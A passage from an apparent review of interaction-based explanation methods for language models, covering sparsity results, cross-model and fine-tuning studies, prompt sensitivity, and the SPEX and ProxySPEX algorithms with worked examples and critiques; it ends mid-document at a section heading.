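Researchers sometimes claim more for the theorem. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, cite it as a reason to treat interactions as the inference patterns that make up a model's internal logic. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, were more careful. They wrote that no theory guarantees that a group with a large weight represents a meaningful and transferable concept, so they tested this with experiments. Experiments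 could provide evidence by showing that a few conditions predict nearly all the outputs, and that the same conditions recur across inputs and models.

### How few conditions are enough

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts*, proved that a network has few large AND weights if it meets three requirements:

- It has no interactions above some maximum order.
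- Its average output rises as masks keep more words.
- Its average output does not collapse when masks keep fewer words. With k′ words kept it must be at least (k′/k)^p times the average with k words kept, for some constant p.

They regard these requirements as common in trained networks, but particular inputs can violate them. In the "never fails" example, the average output is 0 with no words kept, −1.5 with one and +2 with two, which violates the second requirement. Negation can easily cause such violations, so the theorem's requirements are least likely to hold for some of the phrases that make interactions worth studying.

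The experimental evidence is more persuasive. *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled* (2023) examined the question in a large language model, following work on older networks. In 2026, Lou and colleagues reported that a prompt usually yields 50 to 150 interactions, which is about 2% to 7% of the 2,046 AND and OR conditions that ten words allow. The count depends on the threshold for including an interaction, which Lou and colleagues do not state.

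Qin and colleagues ran a more direct test. They dropped the weaker conditions and compared the remaining sum with the model's output on every mask. The strongest 3% to 5% of conditions came close to matching all the outputs, although the evidence is a set of plots rather than an R². Their example question has 13 words and therefore 16,384 possible weights, of which 3% is about 490. That is far fewer than the 8,192 outputs, but still far too many conditions for anyone to read.

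A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), raises this objection to additive explanations in general. It discusses n-Shapley values, which add joint effects of increasingly high order to SHAP scores, and says that such models become harder to interpret as interactions are added. Even a sparse explanation with 50 conditions is long for a ten-word input. The studies below mostly compute statistics from the conditions, so the length of the list matters less.

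### Two runs, two explanations

The most specific criticism of the method comes from within the Shanghai team. Lu Chen and colleagues ran the optimisation twice on one BERT model and one film review sentence, starting from different values of γ. They kept the 100 strongest conditions of each kind from each run, and the two lists overlapped by only 21%. Two random lists of 100 groups from a ten-word text would overlap by about 10%.

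The "never fails" example shows how this can happen. Written with AND conditions alone, its weights are −1, −2 and +5, with a total size of 8. Two other descriptions both have a total size of 6:

- −1 for "fails", +4 for both words, and −1 for either word
- +1 for "never", +3 for both words, and −2 for either word

Both descriptions reproduce all four outputs exactly, and no split has a smaller sum of absolute weights. But "never" has no effect of its own in the first and a positive effect in the second. Lu Chen and colleagues describe their two results as local minima. However, that sum is a convex function of the split, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. Their results more likely differ because of ties like this one or because the search stopped early.

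To address the problem, they analyse together several models trained for the same task and choose the splits that give the models the most conditions in common. They argue that a condition found in several networks is less likely to be an accident of one network, and they report that the new method greatly increases the overlap. This makes the explanations more stable. But because the splits are chosen to maximise agreement, the agreement found is weaker evidence that the models work alike.

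### Interactions shared across language models

Lou and colleagues tested whether the same conditions recur across models by extracting them from each model separately, so that the method itself would not force them to recur. They used 16 open models, from BERT-large to models with 14 billion parameters, and 20 prompts each from financial texts and Wikipedia articles. For each pair of models, they chose a next token that both ranked highly and picked ten meaningful words from the prompt as features. In one prompt, for example, keeping both "strong" and "spatial" raised the log-odds of "variation" by 0.87. They counted an interaction as shared if it exceeded the threshold in both models with the same sign.

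On average, 2 to 22 interactions per prompt were shared and 58 to 78 were not. The shared ones involved fewer words, had larger weights and mostly pushed the score upwards, whereas the others largely cancelled out. To measure how much the shared interactions matter, Lou and colleagues took the absolute value of each group's net effect and calculated the shared group's percentage of the total. This was 61% to 77% among the more advanced models, and lower for older ones such as BERT-large and Falcon-7B. Lou and colleagues suggest that advanced models may be converging on a common set of patterns.

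The measure overstates the role of the shared interactions because positive and negative weights cancel before the division. Suppose the shared weights add up to 2 and the others are +10 and −9.5. The share is then 2 / 2.5 = 80%, although the shared interactions make up only 9% of the total absolute weight. The models are also not independent, since they learned from overlapping text and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B is built on a Llama model. Lou and colleagues present the study as exploratory, and with 20 prompts per source, the ranking of model pairs is best read that way.

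They also interpret the unshared interactions as noise, because these tend to be large groups whose effects cancel. Some probably are noise, but that noise may come from the measurement, because Möbius coefficients magnify errors in the outputs. If each output had an independent error of 1% of the total change from masked to intact text, a ten-word coefficient would typically be off by about 32% of that change.

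Others may reflect a sensible rule that AND and OR conditions describe badly. Suppose a model rates a review as negative when it contains at least two of five complaint words. The smallest total absolute weight the optimiser can reach is 9, for example with a weight of +1 on each of the five OR conditions with four words and −4 on the one with five. This simple rule therefore produces large groups with strong cancellation, just like the supposed noise.

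### What fine-tuning removes

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of inputs and desired responses. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, tracked interactions during fine-tuning to explain why it helps some language models and harms others. They fine-tuned models with three to eight billion parameters in seven combinations of model and dataset: four on Reddit comments labelled by emotion, two on legal questions and one on general instructions. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and analysed the first token of the response. They used a sample of words from each prompt as features, and they report that fewer than ten segments are often enough.

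They sorted the interactions into those that fine-tuning removed, preserved or added. Most removals happened within the first 1,000 training steps. The removed interactions mostly involved many words, cancelled each other out almost completely and almost never occurred in a second model fine-tuned on the same data. The preserved ones were simpler, and in most cases more than half of them, measured by weight, also occurred in the second model. Few new interactions appeared early in fine-tuning. Many appeared later, as the gap between training loss and test loss grew, which is a standard sign of overfitting. Most of these later interactions also involved many words, cancelled each other out and were specific to one model.

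Junpeng Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise and does so quickly. They suggest watching the interactions to decide when to stop training, which seems reasonable. They also suggest that collecting large fine-tuning datasets may bring little benefit, but this does not follow from their experiment. They trained for 30 passes over the same data with 64 examples per step. The emotion dataset has about 58,000 comments, so 1,000 steps cover it roughly once. The long overfitting stage therefore consists almost entirely of repeated examples and provides little evidence of what new examples would have done.

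In another test, they predicted the target token from each type of interaction separately, and the preserved interactions gave a lower test loss than the removed ones. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because the removed interactions' weights almost completely cancel, so their sum is too small to predict much.

### Small changes to a prompt

Language models sometimes change their answer when only the prompt's formatting changes. Qin and colleagues tested 50 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from the ARC and MMLU benchmarks. They put each question into five templates that differed in details like "Answers:" or "ANSWERS:", one colon or two, and "A." or "A)". They treated the words of the question and its options as the features and the template as the background. Qin's team is at Tongji University, but its corresponding author, Wen Shen, also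 co-wrote the sparsity proof by Ren and colleagues.

For every interaction that is strong under at least one of two templates, their sensitivity score compares the scaled weights a and b:

|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|) / 2).

The score is an average over interactions, pairs of templates, and questions. It is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every interaction disappears or reverses its sign. The models scored between 1.268 (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and 1.752 (Mistral-7B-v0.3). Even the lowest score is high, since it corresponds to a weight falling to less than a quarter of its original size.

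When the answer changed, about half of the strong interactions reversed their sign, and only 3% to 7% kept both their sign and their approximate size. In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the weight of the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the weight of the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Most of the interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

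Sensitivity was lower with instruction fine-tuning, larger models, worked examples in the prompt, and dense architectures, which use all their parameters for every token, whereas a mixture of experts uses only some. The first worked example usually helped most. In all four cases, the improvement came mainly from interactions among only a few words, which were already the most stable. This fits the fine-tuning study, where the simple interactions also remained and grew stronger. The ranking of the models barely changed with the threshold (average rank correlation of 0.99 across 16 settings), and the main results held when the researchers paraphrased or reordered instructions.

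Two runs on the same sentence can give such different lists that some of the instability between templates could come from the choice of split. The sensitivity score therefore still needs a baseline, which running the extraction twice under one template would provide. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute values if the extraction is about equally unstable for all of them.

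The interactions sum to the output by construction, so they always change when the output changes. A change in the interactions therefore doesn't by itself explain why an answer changed. It is more informative that the weights change even when the answer stays the same, and that this change depends on the size of the group.

### Ten words at a time

The number of masks doubles with each added word, so researchers have to choose which words to study and always leave the rest unmasked as background. An effect that depends on a background word then appears to depend only on the chosen words.

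The selection rule can determine which interactions are found. Lou and colleagues discard articles, prepositions and conjunctions. For longer instructions, Qin and colleagues merge related words into phrases and leave out the stop words listed in NLTK, a common language-processing toolkit. That list includes "no" and "not", so some negations stay fixed and cannot appear in any interaction. Qin and colleagues kept every word in their multiple-choice questions, which is why "NOT" could appear in the egg question. All three 2026 studies suggest handling longer inputs with algorithms that exploit sparsity, such as those of Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues.

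## Recovering a few interactions among hundreds of words with coded masks

SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, finds groups of up to five interacting words in texts of more than a thousand words without testing the groups one by one. It uses an old idea from medical testing. If only a few of a thousand blood samples are infected, a laboratory can test mixtures of many samples and work out from the results which samples are infected. Similarly, SPEX uses the model's outputs on a small set of masks to compute sums of many Fourier coefficients, then works out from those sums which coefficients matter. Both methods work only if there are few to find.

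Kang and colleagues posted the paper in February 2025 and published it that July at ICML, a large machine learning conference, with the same abstract. The accuracy figures below come from the February version, but the conference poster shows the same margins over other methods for film reviews and for questions about Wikipedia articles.

### Reasons to expect a short list

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) bases SPEX on sparsity and low order, the two premises introduced in the first section. These premises have some theoretical support. *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (2024) cites proofs and experiments in which fully connected networks with zero-or-one inputs learn mostly low-order functions, which therefore have few large Fourier coefficients. But Butler, in *Scalable Attribution and Selection for Machine Learning via Spectral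 Methods*, describes this theory as covering infinitely wide networks with random initial weights, which are very different from a trained transformer.

Lou and colleagues found short lists of AND and OR conditions, but these are weaker support than they seem, because a few such conditions can expand into many Fourier coefficients.

Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on reviews of 256 to 512 words until it reached an R² above 0.9, which is the most direct evidence that a sparse description of those reviews exists.

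### Adding coefficients together in bins

Write a mask as a string m of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each kept word, and an interaction as a string k with a 1 for each of its words. Let ⟨m,k⟩ be 0 if the two strings share an even number of ones, and 1 if they share an odd number. The inverse Fourier formula from the first section then reads

f(m) = Σ_k (−1)^⟨m,k⟩ F(k).

SPEX draws a random matrix M of zeros and ones, with b rows and one column per word, so that each row marks about half of the words. It builds masks by adding rows of M together. The addition is modulo 2, which means that a word marked in two of the added rows drops out again. Each string ℓ of b digits selects one combination of rows, so there are 2^b masks, and the model's output on one of them is

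u(ℓ) = f(Mᵀℓ) = Σ_k (−1)^⟨ℓ,Mk⟩ F(k).

An interaction k affects these outputs only through Mk, a string of b digits. Each digit records whether one row of M contains an odd number of the interaction's words. If two interactions have the same Mk, their terms have the same sign on every mask in the set, so these masks cannot tell them apart. A Fourier transform of the 2^b outputs therefore returns one sum for each possible value j of Mk:

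U(j) = Σ F(k), over all k with Mk = j.

This is the aliasing property. It sorts all 2^n coefficients into 2^b bins and measures the total in each.

Take the four-word sentence "She never fails us" and a matrix M with the rows 1010 and 0101. Adding these rows in every combination gives the masks 0000, 1010, 0101 and 1111, and the 16 coefficients fall into four bins:

| Bin Mk | Coefficients added together |
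|---|---|
| 00 | 0000, 1010, 0101, 1111 |
| 10 | 1000, 0010, 1101, 0111 |
| 01 | 0100, 0001, 1110, 1011 |
| 11 | 1100, 0110, 1001, 0011 |

The coefficients of "never fails" (0110) and "She" (1000) are in different bins, so these four masks are enough to measure both if all other coefficients are zero. The coefficients of "never fails" and "She never" (1100) collide in bin 11, so these masks measure only their sum.

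### Reading the words off the signs

A total in a bin does not reveal which coefficient produced it. To find out, SPEX changes the masks in a systematic way. It takes a string p and flips the state of every word marked in p, so that kept words become masked and masked words become kept. By the shift property, running the model on the flipped masks has a simple effect on each coefficient:

F_p(k) = (−1)^⟨p,k⟩ F(k).

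The coefficient changes sign if p marks an odd number of the interaction's words and otherwise stays the same. Flipping one word at a time therefore shows which words belong to the interaction.

Suppose "never fails" has a coefficient of 2 and every other coefficient is zero. The model then outputs 2 if a mask keeps both or neither of these words, and −2 if it keeps exactly one. The table shows the readings in bin 11 for this case and for two cases in which "She never" also has a nonzero coefficient.

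| Word flipped in every mask | "Never fails" = 2 only | "She never" = 1 as well | "She never" = 2 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| She | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| never | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| fails | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| us | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In the first case, the four shifts return 2, −2, −2 and 2. The minus signs mark the second and third words, so the pattern is 0110, and the size of the four values gives the coefficient. The procedure saves little with only four words because it uses 12 of the 16 possible masks.

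In the second case, two coefficients share the bin, but the signs still follow the larger one. Multiplying each reading by the sign expected for "never fails" gives 1, 3, 1 and 3, which average to 2 because the contribution of "She never" cancels. In the third case, the two coefficients are equally large, so the readings for "She" and "fails" are zero and their signs give no information.

### Fewer shifts with an error-correcting code

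Flipping one word at a time would take 300 shifts for a 300-word review, and each shift means running the model on all 2^b masks again. If a bin held the coefficient of a single word, SPEX could use fewer shifts by numbering the words in binary and using one shift per digit, flipping every word whose number has a 1 in that place. The signs would then give the binary digits of the word's number, and nine shifts would be enough for 511 words.

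That numbering fails for pairs. Words 2 (010) and 3 (011) together produce the pattern 001, which is also the pattern of word 1. BCH codes, which are error-correcting codes from digital communications, add more digits so that every group of up to t words has its own pattern. This takes about t·log₂ n shifts. Kang and colleagues chose t = 5, so a review of 216 to 466 words needs 45 shifts.

The code also works when some signs are wrong. The shifts are the rows of the code's parity matrix P, and without interference the signs give the bits of Pk. In practice, every bin also contains many small coefficients, and sometimes a second large one. If these outweigh the main coefficient under some shift, the sign for that shift is wrong, which flips a bit of Pk, as noise can in a radio message.

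A valid message in this code consists of k followed by Pk. SPEX knows only the second part, so it gives the decoder n zeros followed by the observed signs. The zeros are wrong in as many places as the interaction has words. The decoder can correct t errors in total, so it recovers the interaction whenever

number of wrong signs + order of the interaction ≤ t.

With t = 5, SPEX can recover a pair of words with up to three wrong signs out of 45, but it can recover a group of five only if every sign is correct. It cannot recover groups of six or more words, because their size alone exceeds t. Kang and colleagues chose this value because most of the large coefficients they saw had an order below five.

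Turning each reading into a plus or a minus discards useful information, because a large reading probably has the right sign, while one close to zero could easily have the wrong one. Soft decoding therefore tries several of the most plausible sign patterns, starting with the most likely, until one decodes. It can overcome more wrong signs than the formula allows, but it varies only the signs and not the zeros, so the limit of five words remains. The Python library shapiq, which includes SPEX, uses soft decoding and t = 5 by default. Its default maximum order is 2, however, so users have to raise it to find larger groups.

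### Subtracting what is known and trying again

Some large coefficients will share a bin under any one matrix, so SPEX repeats the measurement with three random matrices. The main experiments use matrices with eight rows, which give 256 bins each. If there are 100 large coefficients, each has a 68% chance of being alone in its bin under one matrix, and a 97% chance of being alone under at least one of the three.

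SPEX resolves the remaining collisions by subtraction. In the four-word example, suppose the large coefficients are "never fails" (0110), "She never" (1100) and the whole sentence (1111), and add a second matrix with the rows 1100 and 0011. "She never" shares a bin with "never fails" under the first matrix and with the whole sentence under the second. But "never fails" is alone in its bin under the second matrix, so SPEX can find it there and subtract it from bin 11 of the first matrix, which leaves "She never" alone in that bin.

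The full procedure repeats these steps:

1. Try to decode every bin.
2. Check that each decoded k belongs in that bin, meaning that Mk = j, and that the readings closely follow the expected signs.
3. Estimate the coefficient by correcting the signs and averaging the readings, first within each bin and then across the bins in which it was decoded.
4. Subtract the coefficient from its bin under all three matrices and put those bins back in the queue.

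The loop ends when no more bins can be decoded. The check in step 2 is so strict that even the mixed bin with coefficients of 2 and 1 could only be decoded in a later round. Engineers call this kind of procedure message passing because estimates pass back and forth between the bins and the coefficients until nothing changes.

By a rough estimate, SPEX tends to miss coefficients that each explain less than a few tenths of a percent of the variance in the outputs, even if thousands of them matter together. If the coefficients it misses account for 24% of the variance, as they do for long reviews in the results below, and are spread evenly over 256 bins, the noise in each bin has a standard deviation about 3% of that of the outputs. A coefficient the same size as this noise would have about one sign in six wrong, or seven out of 45, which is too many for the basic decoder. A coefficient twice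 as large would have about one wrong sign, and the decoder would usually recover it.

Kang and colleagues adapted the procedure from a 2014 algorithm, which failed on every problem in their paper when they used it unchanged. They leave theoretical analysis of their version to future work, so the evidence for it is experimental.

### Accuracy on reviews and questions

The experiments used three datasets. Sentiment contains 160 film reviews, 20 in each of eight length groups, and the model is a DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) trained to classify sentiment. The questions in DROP require counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage, and those in HotpotQA require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. For these two datasets, Kang and colleagues used 100 examples each and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters. The features are words in Sentiment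 and DROP and sentences in HotpotQA.

The table gives the average R² on random test masks. The Banzhaf and LIME surrogates contain only word or sentence scores. Faith-Banzhaf, from the earlier section on small groups, fits every group up to a chosen order, and the table uses the highest feasible order.

| Dataset and length | SPEX | Banzhaf | LIME | Faith-Banzhaf (order) | Coefficients SPEX found |
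|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 (4) | 370 |
| Sentiment, 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.90 (2) | 150 |
| Sentiment, 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.63 | – | 114 |
| Sentiment, 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.62 | – | 100 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | – | 82 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.53 (2) | 77 |
| DROP, 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.43 | – | 59 |
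| DROP, 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.43 | – | 57 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.84 (4) | 108 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.59 (2) | 79 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | – | 73 |

The Banzhaf column is the most useful comparison. Apart from estimation error, Banzhaf values give the best possible linear surrogate on uniformly random masks, so no list of word scores could do much better than 0.62 on reviews of 256 to 511 words. The gain to 0.76 must come from interactions. It reduces the typical prediction error modestly, from 62% to 49% of the standard deviation of the outputs, or by about a fifth.

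On DROP passages of the same length, the gain is only 0.04. The DROP results also fall from 0.67 to 0.48 as passages get longer, then rise to 0.55 for passages of 512 to 1,023 words. Much of this variation may be chance, because only 100 passages are spread over several length groups.

The perfect score on the shortest reviews means little, because SPEX came closer to recording the model's outputs than to finding a sparse structure in them. It used more masks, counting repeats, than there are possible masks for a text of up to 14 words, and its surrogates contained on average 37% of all possible coefficients.

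Where it is feasible to fit every group up to some order, SPEX has no clear advantage in accuracy. On HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, third-order Faith-Banzhaf reached 0.72 and SPEX 0.67. Kang and colleagues suggest that a more refined version would choose between SPEX and a direct regression on all small groups, depending on the length of the text. They recommend using parity terms in that regression, having found that these usually predict better than AND terms. Both sets of terms can describe the same functions, so the difference presumably comes from how the regression penalises large weights.

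The number of coefficients and R² both fall as the texts get longer. The shorter lists for long texts therefore show what SPEX could detect, and the model may well use more interactions. Butler and colleagues state in their 2026 summary that SPEX retains the high faithfulness of existing methods as the input grows to thousands of features. The fall in R² from 1.00 to 0.71 does not fit that claim, although SPEX stays ahead of the word scores throughout.

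Kang and colleagues give an example of what they call a Fourier surrogate, for the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". It contains −0.45 for "never", −0.61 for "fails", −0.01 for "to", +0.37 for "impress", +0.70 for "never fails", −0.53 for "never" with "impress", and +0.97 for "never", "fails" and "impress" together. If these were Fourier coefficients with a 1 for each kept word, hiding "never" would raise the score by 0.70, which contradicts their account of the sentence. The numbers make sense as AND conditions, where each one counts only if all its words are kept. They then add up to +0.44 for the full sentence and −0.25 without "never", and "fails" and "never" are each negative alone. Reading them as Fourier coefficients with a 1 for each masked word would also give the right signs, so a list of this kind is easy to misread.

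### Removing the most influential words

R² measures prediction over all masks, but a user often wants to know which few words matter most. In the removal test, the surrogate chooses the r words whose removal it predicts will change the output most. The experimenter then masks those words and measures the actual change relative to the original output:

Rem(r) = |f(intact text) − f(text without the r chosen words)| / |f(intact text)|.

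Kang and colleagues removed three to seven features at a time. On inputs of 32 to 63 features, SPEX did about as well as second-order indices on Sentiment and better than all other methods on DROP and HotpotQA. On inputs of 64 to 127 features, the only other feasible methods were word-score methods, and SPEX beat them on all three datasets.

The effects differ greatly in size between datasets. On Sentiment reviews of 64 to 127 words, the changes were larger than the original score, which is enough to reverse a prediction. On DROP they were around 1% of the original score, and on HotpotQA half a percent or less. The lead on DROP and HotpotQA is therefore in finding words and sentences that barely affect the result, at least on this scale.

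SPEX did worse in later tests with fewer masks. Butler and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on SPEX, developed ProxySPEX, a successor that takes less compute. They compared SPEX with LASSO, a linear fit that sets weak weights to zero. SPEX was competitive with LASSO in R² only at the larger mask counts. In the removal test, it beat LASSO on Sentiment but not on DROP, HotpotQA or a set of captioned images, even with the most masks. For an input of 100 sentences, the largest count was about 5,300 masks, roughly a sixth of what the original experiments used. Butler and colleagues attribute the removal result to too few masks.

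The original paper reported better results with few masks. SPEX still often beat linear and second-order models when given a sixteenth of the usual number. The later tests used somewhat different inputs and baselines, which may explain the disagreement. It is safer to conclude that the accuracy figures in the table depend on making many model calls.

### Agreement with human-marked sentences

In HotpotQA, human annotators labeled the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues used these labels to test whether the strongest interactions involve those sentences. For each of the top ten interactions, they calculated the share of its sentences that were labeled, then averaged the ten shares. They compared SPEX with Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shapley of order three, because every question can be answered from three or fewer sentences.

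SPEX had the highest rate at every number of masks. According to the conference poster, it led by 8.8 percentage points with 1,344 masks, 9.2 with 5,376 and 6.2 with 21,504. SPEX came close to its best result with few masks, while the other two methods needed many more to approach that result.

The rates are about 30% or lower, but groups chosen at random would score only 12.5% on average if three of 24 sentences were marked. A perfect score is also impossible. Two marked sentences can form only three groups (each alone, and the pair), so the other seven interactions in the top ten must include unmarked sentences, and the highest possible score is 77%.

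A more serious limitation is that the measure doesn't require a method to find any interactions, since a list gets full credit for each marked sentence it includes as a separate item. The measure therefore tests whether the method finds the relevant sentences, and only indirectly whether it groups them correctly. The human labels also mark the sentences a reader needs, but the model may have used something else. If the model could answer from its training data alone, a faithful explanation would give the marked sentences little weight and score badly.

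A single example tests the grouping more directly. The question is on which day of the week a magazine comes out, and the magazine is identified only as the one that nominated the actor George Rainsford for an award. One sentence names the award, and two sentences in another article describe the magazine *TV Choice* and state that it goes on sale every Tuesday. Among 128 sentences, SPEX ranked these three as the strongest interaction of order three. A text of that length has 341,376 possible groups of three sentences, so this was very unlikely to happen by chance. Data on how often it happens across the dataset would be more convincing.

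### What R² on random masks measures

R² mostly reflects the model's behaviour on text with about half its words masked. For a 300-word review, none of the 10,000 test masks will leave the text nearly intact.

This could affect the interactions as well as the score. In a text with 150 placeholders, most of the grammar is gone, and a classifier may have little to rely on except a few strongly positive or negative words. Some of the sparsity that SPEX exploits might therefore come from the masking. The model may combine words in more complicated ways on complete sentences, and random masks would rarely reveal this. Butler lists finding ways to change the input while keeping it similar to normal text as a key challenge for the whole approach.

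The choice of placeholder can also affect results. *ICE* (2026) tested word-score explanations with different ways of removing words, and faithfulness scores differed by as much as 44 percentage points between them. In 18 of 56 English settings that deleted words, the explanations were "anti-faithful" when compared with random baselines. *ICE* recommends reporting results for at least two ways of removing words and treating any disagreement as real uncertainty. This advice also applies to SPEX, whose published results for text use only the unknown-word symbol, although the *ICE* scores measure something other than the R² of a surrogate.

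The metric also disadvantages SHAP, whose R² falls from 0.62 on the shortest reviews to −6.77 at 256 to 511 words and −17.31 at 1,024 to 2,047. Shapley values have a different aim, as the first section explained, and a simple offset in their predictions can make R² this low. Suppose a classifier gives 0 to a fully masked review and 4 to the intact one, and its outputs on half-masked versions average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4 (invented values). Shapley values add up to 4, so they predict about 2 for a half-masked review, which is 1 too high on average. That offset alone keeps R² at or below −5.25, even if the scores rank the words perfectly.

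However, a different aim cannot explain every negative value. Third-order Shapley–Taylor indices scored −710.85 on reviews of 16 to 31 words, and second-order Faith-Shapley scored −19.14 on the shortest HotpotQA inputs, although its fourth-order version reached 0.73. Such erratic values suggest that the estimates were poor, so they are weak evidence about the indices themselves.

Anyone who uses SPEX to explain a particular prediction can check whether the surrogate matches the model near the original text, where its accuracy matters. For a 300-word review, comparing the two on the intact text and on every version with one word removed takes 301 model calls, less than 1% of the 35,328 masks that SPEX uses at that length. The removal test partly checks this too, because a text with three to seven words missing is still close to the original.

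### When the coefficients are not sparse

SPEX can fail without sparsity because too many large coefficients fall into the same bins. With 1,000 equally large coefficients and 256 bins, each bin would contain about four of them, and only 6% of the coefficients would be alone under at least one of the three matrices. The decoder would find few clean patterns to start from, so it would have little to subtract. Adding rows to M would help, but each one doubles the number of masks.

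Rules that are simple to state can produce this situation. Butler gives high-order AND and OR terms as the standard case, since a single AND condition on ten words spreads over 1,024 Fourier coefficients. A model might well behave this way when its prompt has a long list of requirements, for example if it approves an application only when all ten required facts are present.

A low R² on test masks usually means that the surrogate is missing something, as with DROP, where about half of the variance remains unexplained. But this check can also miss a large AND condition. If the condition requires ten words, a random mask keeps all of them only once in 1,024 times. Even if the condition raised the output by three standard deviations, it would account for less than 1% of the variance over random masks, so SPEX could miss it completely and lose less than 0.01 in R². Yet the condition holds on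 the intact text and may decide the answer.

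## Fitting a tree model to masked outputs and reading interactions from it

SPEX arranges its masks so that a decoder can recover the interactions from the outputs. ProxySPEX, its successor by Butler and colleagues, draws masks at random and uses an ordinary machine-learning model to find the interactions. It reaches the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth as many model calls, but it relies on one more assumption, called hierarchy: if an interaction among several words is important, interactions among fewer of those words are likely to be important too.

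The procedure has four steps:

1. Keep or mask each word at random and record the model's output. The experiments use α·n·log₂ n masks for a text of n words, with α between 2 and 8.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the output from the mask.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keep only the largest.
4. Optionally, refit the sizes of those coefficients to the recorded outputs by regression, if this lowers the error on held-out masks.

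A decision tree repeatedly splits the masks by whether they keep a particular word, and predicts one number for each final group, or leaf. Training is greedy, which means that each step picks the split that reduces the error most. Gradient boosting adds up many trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Butler and colleagues try 500, 1,000 or 5,000 trees with a maximum depth of three, five or no limit, and choose among these settings by cross-validation. A tree of depth three has at most three splits between its root and a leaf, so it can't represent an interaction of more than three words. SPEX limits interactions to five words, but ProxySPEX has no such limit when tree depth is unlimited.

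### Two splits worked by hand

In the "never fails" example from the first section, the output was 0 with neither word, −1 with only "never", −2 with only "fails" and +2 with both. A greedy tree with two splits starts with "never", because the average output is 0.5 with "never" and −1 without it, a larger gap than for "fails". It then splits the masks that keep "never" by whether they also keep "fails". The three resulting leaves have values of −1 if "never" is masked, −1 if only "never" is kept, and +2 if both are kept.

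The extraction algorithm, by Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, works upwards from the leaves. A leaf has only a constant coefficient, which is its value. At a split on word i, the algorithm takes each coefficient in the branch where i is masked (v_masked) and the matching one in the branch where i is kept (v_kept), and replaces them with two new ones:

- for the same group of words, (v_masked + v_kept) / 2
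- for that group with i added, (v_masked − v_kept) / 2

The lower split, on "fails", joins leaves of −1 and +2. Its constant is therefore 0.5 and its coefficient for "fails" is −1.5. The upper split, on "never", joins this branch with the remaining leaf:

| Coefficient in the branches | "never" masked | "never" kept | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | −1 | 0.5 | −0.25 (constant) | −0.75 ("never") |
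| "fails" | 0 | −1.5 | −0.75 ("fails") | +0.75 (both words) |

The four results reproduce the tree's predictions exactly. The model's own coefficients were −0.25 for the constant, −0.75 for "never", −0.25 for "fails" and +1.25 for both words, so the tree gets the first two right and misses the others by 0.5 each. The tree's R² is 0.77. A second tree of the same size, fitted to the first one's errors, raises R² to 0.94. The two trees' coefficients are added together, so the method works the same way for an ensemble of thousands of trees.

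A tree of depth d can have up to 4^d coefficients, because it has up to 2^d leaves and each leaf can contribute to all 2^d subsets of the words on its path. Most of these coefficients are tiny. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 were enough to match the R² of the full set on film reviews and captioned images.

### The evidence for hierarchy

To measure hierarchy, Butler and colleagues take the k largest Fourier coefficients and check, for each group of words on the list, what share of the groups with one word fewer are also on it. The direct subset rate is the average of these shares:

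DSR = (1/k) Σ_S (1/|S|) · (number of words i in S for which S without i is on the list).

The empty group always scores 1. Their example is a list of four groups: the empty one, {1}, {2} and {1,3}. {1} and {2} also score 1 each, since removing their only word leaves the empty group, which is on the list. Removing word 3 from {1,3} leaves {1}, which is on the list, but removing word 1 leaves {3}, which is not, so {1,3} scores ½. The direct subset rate is the average, (1 + 1 + 1 + ½) / 4 = 7/8.

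They ran SPEX on 20 samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task until R² exceeded 0.9. The rate was above 80% for every list length they tried. They also calculated a looser and a stricter measure. The staircase rate counts a group if it can be built up one word at a time with every intermediate group on the list, and it was close to 100%. The strong hierarchy rate counts a group only if all its subsets are on the list, and it fell somewhat as the lists got longer. In the four-group example, the staircase rate is 100% and the strong hierarchy rate is 75%.

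A direct subset rate of 80% is less impressive than it looks, because each individual word on the list scores 1 as long as the constant is there too. If a list of 100 has the constant, 60 single words and 39 pairs, and only one word from each pair is also listed on its own, the rate is still 80.5%. SPEX also allows more decoding errors for small groups than for large ones, which probably favours single words and pairs. A comparison with random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the rate reflects the model.

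The paper's title refers to LLMs, but the two models in this test were DistilBERT and CLIP. Butler and colleagues did not report the rate for the Llama models they used in other experiments.

### Hierarchy from the Fourier basis alone

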